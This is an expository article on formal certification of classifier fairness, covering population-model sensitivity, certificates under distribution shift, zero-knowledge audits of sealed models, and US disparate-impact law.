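The lender in the first example could publish two valid certificates of fairness without mentioning the two tests it would fail. A certificate therefore has to name the measure, the groups and the tolerance, including whether the tolerance limits a difference or a ratio. The groups matter because the lender who refuses every Black woman passes when race and sex are tested separately. For any measure that involves errors, the certificate also has to specify which outcome counts as correct.

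A more informative certificate would report rates for each group instead of a verdict of fair or unfair. For a yes-or-no classifier, a group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine its selection rate and predictive value, so readers could check whichever group measure they preferred. FairSquare and VeriFair already calculate bounds on some of these rates to reach their verdicts. Reporting the rates would not cover individual fairness, which needs its own proof.

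Somebody still has to decide which failures are acceptable, and the researchers who build the tools mostly decline to. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, note that the right notion of fairness can depend on context. Others suggest definitions for particular settings. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity suits employment and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Matsui Smola and Smola think error rates may be the priority in the courts, and selection rates in hiring.

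Even within one setting, people have different interests. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge reading a score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. Where the law does not settle the question, Bell and colleagues recommend consulting the people affected and subject experts, and fixing the tolerance in advance. The measure and the groups should also be fixed in advance, because a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can pick a combination that the classifier passes.

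## How far a proof depends on the assumed population

A certificate that states its measure, groups and tolerance can still mislead if the real applicants differ from the population model. Bastani and colleagues introduced VeriFair with a job-offer program that rejects only people who are from outside the top five colleges and have five years' experience or less. The program passed the 80% test when women averaged 10 years' experience but failed when they averaged 8.

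In the original population model, fifth place is two standard deviations below the mean college rank, so 97.7% of applicants are from outside the top five. Five years' experience is two standard deviations below the men's mean but only one below the women's, so 2.3% of men and 15.9% of women have five years or less. College and experience are independent within each sex, which gives these offer rates:

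Men: 1 − 0.977 × 0.023 = 0.978

Women: 1 − 0.977 × 0.159 = 0.845

The ratio is 0.86. The next table repeats the calculation with other values for women's average experience:

| Women's mean experience | Women with five years or less | Women's offer rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15.9% | 84.5% | 0.86 |
| 9 years | 21.2% | 79.3% | 0.81 |
| 8 years | 27.4% | 73.2% | 0.75 |

The ratio falls to 0.8 when the women's mean is about 8.8 years, so an error of 14 months in that one number is enough to change the verdict. The program also fails if the women's mean really is 10 years but their standard deviation is above 6.6 years instead of 5.

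Other errors in the assumed population hardly change the ratio. If women came from colleges ranked ten places lower on average, it would fall only from 0.864 to 0.861, because so few applicants qualify through their college. Rerunning the verifier with different numbers shows which assumptions affect the result most, which a single verdict doesn't show.

### How a population model goes wrong

Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting a population model to data, for instance with a Bayesian network or a generative neural network. The fitted model reproduces any flaws in the data, and drawing millions of artificial people from it adds no information about real ones.

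The simplest problem is having too few records. If an analyst estimates women's average experience from 25 applicants, the 95% margin of error is about two years, wide enough to include means that give opposite verdicts. Ruling out a mean of 8.8 years takes about 70 women if the true mean is 10, and about 2,700 if it is 9.

Records also go out of date. FairSquare's population models came from the Adult data, which *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced to a 1994 survey. The classifiers try to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which in 1994 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population and the 89th for women. In comparable data from 2018, about 37% of workers earned more than that. New data may not be available when it is most needed. According to *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), the Census Bureau's main annual survey had no standard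 one-year estimates for 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

A population model can have the right average for every feature and still leave out how the features depend on one another or on group membership. Such omissions changed the verdict for most of FairSquare's learned classifiers and hid nearly all of the disparity in the insurance example. But they are not always serious. In the job-offer program, the ratio stays between 0.84 and 0.88 whatever the correlation between college rank and experience within each sex.

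Data on past applicants leave out people who chose not to apply. Suppose the women who might apply for the job average 8 years' experience, and 27.4% of them have five years or less. Half of that less experienced group expect a rejection and don't apply. Among the women who do apply, 15.9% have five years or less, the same share as in the original population model. A model fitted to past applicants would give a ratio of 0.86, while the ratio among everyone who might apply is 0.75.

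The data can also include people whose group is not recorded. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that estimates members' race from their surnames and locations. People who report their own race differ systematically from those who do not, so comparing the estimates with self-reports checks them only for people who report. According to the paper, disparities also look smaller when the data includes people whose names and locations reveal little about their race. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67. If half the members of each group have uninformative names and locations, and each of them counts as half a person in each group, the measured rates are 55% and 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.82.

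Biased labels affect only the fairness measures that use true outcomes. If supervisors underrate women who do their jobs well, a population model fitted to the supervisors' ratings will make a certificate of equalized odds unreliable, but not a certificate of statistical parity.

Finally, people respond to decisions, and possibly to certificates. If the employer in the job-offer example publishes its proof of fairness, the less experienced women who had stayed away may decide to apply. If they did, the ratio would fall from 0.86 to 0.75, and the program would fail the test.

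### From state to state and year to year

Ding and colleagues built a replacement for the Adult data from a much larger census survey, with separate data sets for every US state and each year from 2014 to 2018. To test how well fairness carries over to other states, they trained income classifiers on data from one state, adjusted them to select white and Black people at equal rates there, and ran them on data from the other 49. The gap between the groups varied substantially from state to state, and a classifier that achieved parity in its original state could lose it in another.

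The accuracy lost by adjusting each group's cut-offs for fairness also varied, from less than 1% in some states to nearly 5% in others. The same adjustment, applied to the whole country at once, cut the national gap in selection rates from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3. A certificate for the national population would then be correct, but it would not cover any particular state.

Two papers trained classifiers on Californians and tested them in other states. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), two standard methods of equalising error rates missed the target in all 11 test states, where between 68% and 95% of residents are white. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) has a more encouraging result for predicting who has public health insurance. Its new training method gave the most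 equal error rates of the five methods compared in all eight test states, but it predicted less well than its rivals in Florida, Georgia and Texas, the three states that differed most from the others.

A model's accuracy and fairness seem to change less over a few years than from one place to another. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018, its accuracy declined slightly but the gap in selection rates hardly changed.

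A longer study, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), found more change. Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed them from 2014 to 2023. At the start, all three models had false alarm rates 9 to 13 percentage points higher for men than for women, and the gap widened in all three over the following decade. Differences by race were more stable, although the pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white ones.

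The two studies are compatible. Ding and colleagues tracked selection rates over four uneventful years, while Davis and colleagues tracked error rates over a decade that included the pandemic. The hospital study was exploratory and tested many trends without correcting for their number, but it had far more data than most studies of this kind.

Davis and colleagues also recalibrated the models whenever their predicted risks became unreliable for patients overall. For readmission, recalibration returned the gap between men and women to nearly its original size. For pneumonia, it left the gap in false alarms unchanged and improved the predicted risks more for men, who made up 91% of the patients, than for women. Without recalibration, the predicted risks had become more equal in quality only because they got worse for men, so a small gap is not always a sign of improvement. A certificate therefore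 has to be renewed after a model is updated, even if the population stays the same.

### Certifying a whole neighbourhood

The technical reply to all this is to prove fairness for every population within a stated distance of the assumed one. If P is the population model, the verifier has to show that the property holds for every population Q with

distance(P, Q) ≤ ρ

The result depends on how one measures distance. Wasserstein distance is the least average amount by which one would have to move people, in terms of their features, to turn P into Q. Hellinger distance instead compares how common each kind of person is:

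H(P, Q)² = 1 − Σ √(p(z) × q(z))

Here p(z) and q(z) are the shares of people of kind z in the two populations. For continuous features, the sum becomes an integral. The distance is 0 when the populations are identical and 1 when they have no kind of person in common. In the job-offer example, lowering women's average experience from 10 years to 8 produces a population at a Hellinger distance of about 0.10 from the original.

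A proof for a whole neighbourhood of populations has to cover the worst one, which may be much worse than a typical one. Lowering every woman's experience by the same amount doesn't change the job-offer verdict until the reduction reaches 1.2 years. But if only the women with between 5 and 6.2 years of experience are affected, and each drops to exactly five, the program rejects an extra 6% of women and fails the test, although the average change across all women is only two weeks. A Wasserstein certificate for this program could therefore cover only a tiny distance.

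### When only the mix of people changes

In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) certify an upper limit on a classifier's average loss, such as its error rate, in any population that is within Hellinger distance ρ and has the same base rate in every group. They require equal base rates because perfect statistical parity and equalized odds can then both hold.

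One certification method divides people into subpopulations by group and true outcome. Under sensitive shifting, the sizes of the subpopulations can change but the mix of people within each one stays the same. General shifting allows both to change.

The division makes the problem manageable because the distance between two populations splits neatly into parts. If subpopulation i makes up a share pᵢ of P and qᵢ of Q, the condition H(P, Q) ≤ ρ is the same as

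Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ) × (1 − H(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)²) ≥ 1 − ρ²

Under sensitive shifting, every H(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) is zero, so only the shares are unknown. When base rates are equal, each share is the group's size multiplied by the overall rate of the outcome, so two groups and two outcomes leave only two unknowns.

The lender from the discussion of conflicting definitions, with 1,200 applicants in each group, makes a convenient example:

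| | Share of applicants | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 25% | 35% |
| Group A, would default | 25% | 43% |
| Group B, would repay | 12.5% | 35% |
| Group B, would default | 37.5% | 14% |

The lender's average error rate is 29%. The two groups have base rates of 50% and 25%, and the nearest population in which the base rates are equal is at a distance of 0.093. If ρ is smaller than that, there is no population to check and the method gives no certificate. At ρ = 0.15, the worst population has two-thirds of its people in group A and a base rate of about 40%. The lender's error rate in that population is 34%, so the method certifies an error rate of at most 34%.

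Whether a nearby population with equal base rates exists depends only on the applicants, so even a lender who never made a mistake would get no certificate at ρ = 0.05. But Kang and colleagues treat the lack of such a population as a sign that the model's fairness is generally low.

The 34% limit is also a poor guide to the difference between the groups. Sensitive shifting leaves the people in each subpopulation unchanged, so the false positive rates remain 43% and 14% in every population covered. In the worst of these populations, the selection-rate ratio is 0.67. Kang and colleagues do prove that if the error rate in every subpopulation is at most ε, the groups' selection rates and error rates differ by at most ε, but a limit on the average error rate does not guarantee this.

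General shifting takes two more steps. The first bounds how much the error rate within each subpopulation could rise, using only the mean and variance of the classifier's errors there. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of a subpopulation, a shift of 0.1 within it can raise the error rate to 20%, and a shift of 0.2 can raise it to 32%. The second step divides the possible shares into small ranges, finds an upper limit for each range, and takes the highest.

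Neither kind of certificate requires looking inside the classifier, so the computation doesn't grow with the size of the network. Because the means and variances come from a sample, Kang and colleagues replace them with confidence intervals, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

They tested the limits on six data sets, generating 30,000 random populations with equal base rates for each data set. Under sensitive shifting, the worst of these populations usually came close to the certified limit, so the limit was not much higher than necessary. Under general shifting, the limits were looser but still informative. They also describe the calculation as convex, which would make the best solution easy to find. Strictly, it is not convex because it multiplies two unknowns together, but it has so few unknowns that a fine grid search would work.

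### When the people themselves differ

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) certifies a limit on the disparity itself, the gap between two groups' rates, in every population within Wasserstein distance δ of the assumed one. The distance is defined so that no one's group or true outcome can change. The size of each subpopulation therefore stays fixed while the people in it can change, which is the reverse of sensitive shifting. By design, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the labels.

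The algorithm finds the worst population much as in the job-offer example. It calculates how far each person is from the line between approval and refusal. It then moves people across the line, starting with those who add the most disparity per unit of distance moved, until it has used up the permitted distance.

Many people are usually close to the decision boundary, so even a small movement matters. When Ehyaei and colleagues limit the average movement to δ, the worst disparity typically grows with the square root of δ for small δ, so a quarter of the movement can cause half of the increase.

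Small groups make the limit much weaker. If nobody can move by more than δ, a simple version of the guarantee is

disparity ≤ measured disparity + (share of people within δ of the line) / (share of the smaller group)

Suppose the measured gap is 2 percentage points and 1% of people are within δ of the line. If the smaller group makes up half the population, the guaranteed maximum gap is 4 points. It rises to 12 points if the group makes up 10%, and to 52 points at 2%, which is practically useless. This calculation assumes that everyone near the line might belong to the smaller group. The full algorithm gives a tighter bound by counting how many people from each group are near it.

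The certificate must also allow for sampling error. When Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly measured the same classifier's fairness on samples of 1,000 people, the results varied widely on some data sets, especially one of home-equity loan applications. To cover the true population, they enlarge δ by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. In 10,000 trials on the loan data, the worst-case figure usually exceeded the true disparity, as it should.

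### Similar people in a shifted population

A proof of individual fairness over all inputs doesn't depend on an assumed population, but it has to cover people who will never apply. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They aim for a proof that covers more than a fixed sample but not every possible input.

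For each person x, let I(x) be the largest difference between the network's score for x and its score for anyone similar to x. Wicker and colleagues look for a number ε such that the average of I(x) is at most ε in every population within Wasserstein distance γ of the data.

They first draw a box around each person, large enough to contain everyone similar to that person. Bound propagation then gives the lowest and highest scores the network could produce in the box, and the difference between the two is an upper limit on I(x). This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

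To cover shifted populations, the method expands each person's box to include every place that person could move to. It then looks for the way of dividing the permitted movement among people that gives the highest average limit. The result is always conservative, because the network's behaviour at any point in a box cannot be worse than the limit for the whole box.

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on three of Ding and colleagues' prediction tasks, with sex as the protected attribute, γ = 0.1 and networks of 512 hidden neurons. A limit of 1 means that two similar people could get completely different scores, so it guarantees nothing:

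| Training method | Income | Employment | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex removed from the inputs | 82.0% accurate, limit 1.00 | 80.9%, limit 1.00 | 72.1%, limit 1.00 |
| Penalty for unfairness around each person | 77.1%, limit 0.13 | 74.3%, limit 0.18 | 69.9%, limit 0.29 |
| Penalty for unfairness in shifted populations | 72.5%, limit 0.04 | 72.4%, limit 0.07 | 68.1%, limit 0.07 |

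Training for the certificate clearly works, but it lowers accuracy considerably. On the insurance task, the certified networks may be too inaccurate to be useful. In Ding and colleagues' national data, always predicting the more common outcome is right 70.2% of the time, which is better than either certified network. A network that always gives the same answer is also perfectly fair to individuals. Wicker and colleagues' data may have had a somewhat different base rate, so the comparison is approximate.

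The limits are also averages, so a value of 0.04 could mean a tiny difference for everyone or a complete reversal for one person in 25. They describe the 1,000 people in the test, not the population they were drawn from. Wicker and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.043 at 95% confidence for a sample of this size, which is as large as the best limit in the table. A sharper formula might reduce this margin when most values are close to zero.

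The limits loosen as networks grow, even if the networks are no less fair, because bound propagation loses precision with every layer. They also loosen as γ increases. To measure this, Wicker and colleagues searched for shifted populations with high unfairness, which gives a lower limit to compare with the upper one. For a small network, the gap between them grew to almost a factor of ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

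### Who sets the distance

None of these methods determines how far the real population might be from the assumed one. Kang and colleagues let the user choose this distance, ρ, and Wicker and colleagues recommend relying on knowledge of the field. A developer who chooses alone has a reason to pick a small distance, since fairness is easier to certify for smaller distances.

Past differences between populations are a more objective guide to choosing the distance. To certify a model trained in California for use elsewhere, Wicker and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states and took the upper quartile, which a quarter of the pairs exceed. It was about 0.15 for the employment data and 0.4 for the insurance data, both larger than the 0.1 used in the table above. At these distances, the lower limits closely matched the worst unfairness observed in other states. The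 upper limits were higher but still reasonably close for networks trained with the penalty.

Guarding against a large shift can make a classifier nearly useless. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* also tested Shifty, an earlier method that trains classifiers to stay fair when the population changes. Shifty kept unfairness low in every setting, but its accuracy on the COMPAS data was close to 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

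The distances are hard for anyone outside the field to judge. What a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 means depends on how the developer scaled the features, including how many years of experience count as much as ten places in a college ranking. A Hellinger distance doesn't depend on this scaling, but few people could say whether 0.1 is large, and few regulators would guess that it corresponds to women having two years less experience than assumed.

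When a population model has only a few important numbers, certifying a range for each may be more useful than certifying a distance from the assumed population. A verifier could prove that the job-offer program passes as long as women average at least 8.9 years' experience and everything else stays the same. An employer could check this condition against its own applicants, and a critic could dispute it without knowing any mathematics. The guarantee would not cover unexpected kinds of change, such as a shortage of women with just over five years' experience, which a guarantee based on distance would include.

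*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) proposes that auditors who apply a threshold from one population to another should treat the result as evidence under distribution shift and justify the transfer. The same rule would suit certificates. For the job-offer program, it would mean showing that the new applicants' experience is similar enough, not just repeating that the program passed. If nobody can justify a range or a distance, monitoring the real decisions is safer.

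## Certificates for models the auditor cannot see

Anyone can inspect a published population model, but the classifier that goes with it is usually a company secret. FairSquare, Libra and Fairify all need the classifier's code or weights. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues point out in *Certified but Private* (2026) that weights are valuable property, and that revealing them can help attackers and expose information about the people in the training data. A hospital that revealed its weights might break privacy law.

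VeriFair only has to run the classifier, so a company can allow the audit without revealing how the classifier works. But the auditor then has to trust that the company uses the same model for its customers. A company could also run a verifier privately and publish the result, but it has an interest in that result and nobody outside could check it. With cryptography, a company can prove something about a model without showing the model to anyone.

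### Sealed models and private proofs

A commitment ties the company to one model without revealing the model's weights. The company puts the weights and a random string through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company cannot in practice find different weights that give the same code, so it can no longer change the model without being caught.

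A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince an auditor that a statement about the sealed model is true without revealing anything else about the model. If the statement is false, the company has almost no chance of producing a proof that the auditor accepts.

Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, describe a building block of such proofs that is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a lender wants to prove how many of three applicants it approved. For each decision x (1 for yes, 0 for no), the lender holds x and a tag M, while the auditor holds a key K and a secret number Δ, such that

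M = K + Δ × x

The lender and the auditor set up these numbers by exchanging messages that don't reveal x to the auditor or Δ to the lender. Suppose Δ is 7, the keys are 20, 55 and 31, and the decisions are yes, no and yes. The tags are then 27, 55 and 38. The lender announces two approvals and a tag total of 120. The auditor, who has seen none of the decisions, adds up the keys to get 106 and confirms that 106 + 7 × 2 is 120. To claim three approvals, the lender would need a tag total of 127, which it can't calculate without knowing Δ. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess.

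By exchanging more messages, the two sides can also multiply and compare hidden numbers, which is enough to run a whole classifier. But a proof often takes thousands of times as much computing as the calculation it covers.

### From commitment to audit

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, present a scheme that follows a model from certification into use. A lender begins by training a model that gives each applicant a score, and chooses a cut-off for each group that brings the selection rates close together. It commits to the model, the cut-offs and a data set. It then proves that the committed model produces certain hidden decisions on that data set, and that the groups' selection rates differ by no more than an agreed amount. For a logistic regression and 45,222 census records, this took 157 seconds. (Like the linear classifier with a lower cut-off for women, a model adjusted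 in this way will usually fail the attribute-change test.)

Once the model is in use, each applicant sends the lender a signed application and receives a signed decision. The applicant's software sends the auditor a hash of both. This takes about a quarter of a second, because nobody has to produce a zero-knowledge proof while the applicant waits. If the lender's records and the applicant's later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.

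At audit time, the lender commits to its full record of applications and decisions and proves that the gap in selection rates between groups, computed over the whole record, is within the limit. The record could still be false, or the decisions could have come from another model. The auditor therefore picks ν applications from each group at random. For each one, the lender must prove that the decision came from the certified model and that the entry in the record matches the applicant's hash.

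Suppose the lender has cheated to make the gap look smaller by ε. The gap depends on two selection rates, so at least one of them must be wrong by ε/2 or more, which means that at least that share of the group's records is false. The probability of catching the lender is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. To report this 20-point gap as five points, it would have to falsify at least 7.5% of the records in one group, and 100 checks per group would catch it with a probability of 99.96%. Catching a lender that hides a single point with 99% probability takes about 920 checks per group. These numbers don't depend on how many people apply.

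Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 checks per group, which gives a one-point deception about a five-in-a-billion chance of going undetected. (One passage of the paper gives this figure for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.7% for that number.) With logistic regression, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. They didn't run the audit on a network with 42.5 million parameters, but estimated that it would take just under ten seconds per application, averaged over everyone who applied. They also say that proving one output of a network this size takes about nine minutes. At that rate, 7,600 checks would take one machine nearly seven weeks.

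The guarantee assumes that the lender, the applicants and the auditor don't collude, that the lender can't invent applicants, and that applicants describe themselves truthfully. As with a monitor, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and people may have received unfair decisions before the audit finds a problem. But the result covers the people who actually applied. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, makes this the main argument for the scheme, since a certificate based on a fixed data set can fail through distribution shift even if everyone is honest.

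### Certifying the training, or each decision

*Confidential-PROFITT* (2023) certifies how a company trained its model. A decision tree grows by adding questions that split people into branches, and this method limits how much each answer reveals about a person's group. An answer reveals nothing about whether someone is a man or a woman if half of each group goes down each branch, and everything if the question separates the two groups completely. The company commits to the tree and its training data, then proves that the training records' paths through the tree stay within the limits. In experiments on four data sets, the limits made trees fairer, and certification took less than two minutes.

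The certificate does not cover what happens before or after training. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) reported that the researchers were still developing similar certification for data collection and deployment. The company would have to attach a separate proof to each decision to show that the certified tree made it.

FairProof (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) produces a certificate for each person. In an example from the UCSD Machine Learning Group (2024), a bank sends a customer the loan decision, a fairness certificate and a proof that it calculated the certificate correctly. The certificate is a number that measures how far the customer's other features could change, whatever the value of the protected attribute, without changing the decision. Yadav and colleagues measure features in standard deviations,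 so a value of 0.5 covers any change of up to half a standard deviation in a single feature. The proof guarantees that the bank has not overstated the number, but someone still has to decide whether 0.5 is high enough.

Every proof refers to the same published commitment, so the bank can't use a harsher model for some customers. But the method works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions it may have to search grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest network in the experiments had hidden layers of eight and two neurons.

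| | Confidential-PROFITT | FairProof | OATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Statistical parity or equalized odds | Individual fairness around one person | Statistical parity, equalized odds and similar group measures |
| Models | Decision trees and sets of trees | Networks with about 100 parameters | Any classifier that produces a score |
| When | After training | With every decision | Before use, then on real decisions |
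| Time | Under 2 minutes per model | About 1 to 4 minutes per decision | A quarter of a second per decision, plus the audit |

Yadav and colleagues report that FairProof took an average of 1.17 minutes on German credit records, while Franzese and colleagues measured it at nearly four minutes for a network with 130 parameters.

Rathi and colleagues extended OATH to individual fairness. One of their checks compares every pair of applicants, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people. Another compares each applicant with an artificial counterpart who differs only in the protected attribute. This second check needs only 10,000 pairs, but the company has to run the model on the counterparts too.

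Newer methods can handle much larger models. Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, which proves that a network gives the same answer for all inputs close to a given one, and they present it as a way to prove fairness too. It took five minutes on a network with 2.9 million parameters, and checking the proof took ten seconds. Like FairSquare's list of boxes, it relies on an answer being easier to check than to find. The company does the slow bound propagation privately, then proves only that the resulting bounds are valid.

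*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof of group fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates an upper limit on unfairness from the model's weights instead of proving the model's decisions one by one. This is much faster, but a fair model may fail to get a certificate if the limit is too loose.

Proofs of this kind may soon be practical for some language models. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a company's early results for a model with 31 billion parameters, where checking a proof took less than a second. The company did not publish how long it takes to produce one. These proofs show only that the model generated a particular output, not that its outputs are fair.

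### A correct calculation on the wrong data

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a sealed model's selection rates differ by at most five percentage points on a particular data set. Cryptography alone can't prove that the same limit holds in the population. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certified model can behave very differently on new data, even if the new data come from the same population.

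They examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are accuracy schemes whose descriptions either don't specify when the company first sees the test data or suggest using public data. Confidential-PROFITT is also among the six, because it relies on the company to commit to its real training data.

FairProof avoids the problem because it makes a claim about one person and uses no test set, but it gives no assurance before the model is in use. OATH avoids it by auditing real applications. OATH's initial certificate is vulnerable if the lender chooses the data, so most of the protection comes from the later audit. Two members of the Luck team also worked on OATH, but the team's reasoning is easy to check against the descriptions of the two schemes.

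Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a sound certificate. A model should pass only if it has the property in the population, allowing for a small margin and a small probability of error. The margin is necessary because the auditor sees only a sample. If the permitted gap is t and the margin is δ, the auditor accepts a sample gap of up to t + δ. A model with a true gap of at most t will then almost always pass, and one with a true gap above t + 2δ will almost always fail.

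If t is five points and δ is two, the auditor accepts sample gaps of up to seven points, and a certificate rules out true gaps above nine. Models with true gaps between five and nine points may pass or fail. To rule out true gaps above five points, the auditor would have to set t to one, and might then reject models with a true gap of only two.

For accuracy, Luck and colleagues calculate that a sample of 10,000 people is enough for a two-point margin with less than one chance in 1,000 of either kind of error. Measuring a gap between two groups takes more people, about 20,000 from each group by the same inequality, because both selection rates are uncertain. If one group makes up 2% of the population, an auditor who samples at random would need about a million people to find 20,000 from that group.

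### Fresh test data

These calculations are valid only if the test data are independent of the model. Luck and colleagues ensure this through the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a new sample from the population and sends it to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on that sample.

Luck and colleagues prove that this procedure meets their definition with any suitable commitment method and proof system, so many existing schemes could adopt it. Confidential-PROFITT would be harder to adapt because it also checks the individual questions in the tree, and nobody has yet shown that the results of those checks hold for new data.

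Once a company has seen a test set, the auditor can't safely use it again for that company's next model and needs fresh data, which are hard to obtain. Checking equalized odds also requires true outcomes, which may take years to appear for a new group of borrowers.

*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) addresses the further worry that the auditor might choose the data unfairly. Its scheme certifies a model before deployment and generates the test data by coin tossing, in which two parties jointly produce random numbers that neither can control. With 10,000 test cases and a model of 100 small decision trees, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and two seconds to check. If those cases were split equally between two groups, the inequality above would give a margin of about four points, so a certificate for a five-point gap would rule out only true gaps above about 13 points.

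Random selection also leaves open which population the test cases should come from. If an agency published a population model, as Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed, an auditor could easily generate as many new applicants as it needed. Companies could study the model in advance, but they would have to commit to their classifiers before the auditor drew the sample. The certificate would then hold for the agency's modeled population, and the auditor would still need records of real applicants to check how closely the model matches them.

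## Whether certificates inform or mislead regulators

No court or regulator appears to have relied on a formal proof of fairness, and no agency appears to have published the official population model that FairSquare's developers wanted. We can therefore only predict how officials would use such proofs. The nearest evidence comes from the statistical audits they already use.

In 2019, Apple Card customers complained that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's policies and the records of nearly 400,000 applicants, and compared the results of men and women with similar credit characteristics. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. The comparison was close to a test of individual fairness on real applicants. A proof about the model would have covered more kinds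 of people, but it would not have shown whether the bank had applied the model as it claimed.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice settled a case about how Meta's software chose which users saw housing advertisements. The settlement, enforced by a federal court, required Meta to bring the audience that saw an advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the difference between the two audiences, measured by sex, had to be at most 10% for about 92% of these advertisements. Measured by estimated race, it had to be at most 10% for 81% of them. Like a fairness certificate, the settlement specified a measure, the groups to compare and a tolerance. But Meta had to meet the target on real advertisements, and an independent reviewer checked the results.

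### Three steps and a ban

Disparate-impact liability is legal responsibility for a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In US employment law, the claimant first shows that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

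The 80% threshold applies only to the first step, where it is a rule of thumb. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity. A smaller disparity can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if few people applied. If an employer hires 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If another employer hires 50% of 20,000 men and 48% of 20,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

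A population model does not fit this kind of test. VeriFair can generate any number of artificial applicants, and with enough of them even a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point would be statistically significant. The result would show that the classifier's selection rates differ in the model, but not whether the employer's records contain a disparity that chance cannot explain. Courts usually look at the people who applied, or at qualified people in the relevant labour market, and a national population model may not resemble either group.

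Fairness verifiers do not address the second step. Proving that the job-offer program has a ratio of 0.86 does not show whether college rank or experience predicts good work. A program that hired at random would get a better ratio but have no business justification. MLJAR's *Machine Learning Fairness*, a software vendor's Q&A page on fairness certificates, warns that passing a fairness check does not make a model legally compliant.

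US law also restricts the use of protected attributes to correct a disparity. In a 1978 case about pension contributions, the Supreme Court asked whether an employer would have treated a person differently if that person's sex had been different. This is almost the same as the attribute-change test. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

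Some certified models could conflict with these rules. FairSquare proved that a linear classifier with a lower cut-off for women was fair, and OATH's certification starts with a lender that chooses a separate cut-off for each group. A fairness shield reverses decisions according to a person's group. If an employer used one of these methods to score applicants, a certificate of statistical parity could also be evidence that the employer had broken the law. It is less clear whether a developer would break the law by using protected attributes only during training, to choose a single model that applies the same rule to everyone. Searches for less discriminatory models often work this way.

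### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to begin repealing regulations that imposed it. The Transportation Department said in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory merely because they disproportionately harm one group, and now requires the discrimination to be intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

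The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, which brought it into line with other agencies, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority when they do not allege intent, and that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The second argument has some force against separate cut-offs, but less against replacing one race-blind model with another that is equally accurate and has a smaller disparity.

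The Department of Health and Human Services has also dropped the standard, in a final rule that KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyses. The rule concerns Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. It could affect cases like the algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Nobody appears to have designed that algorithm to disadvantage Black patients, so the department would have difficulty acting against it if it had to prove intent.

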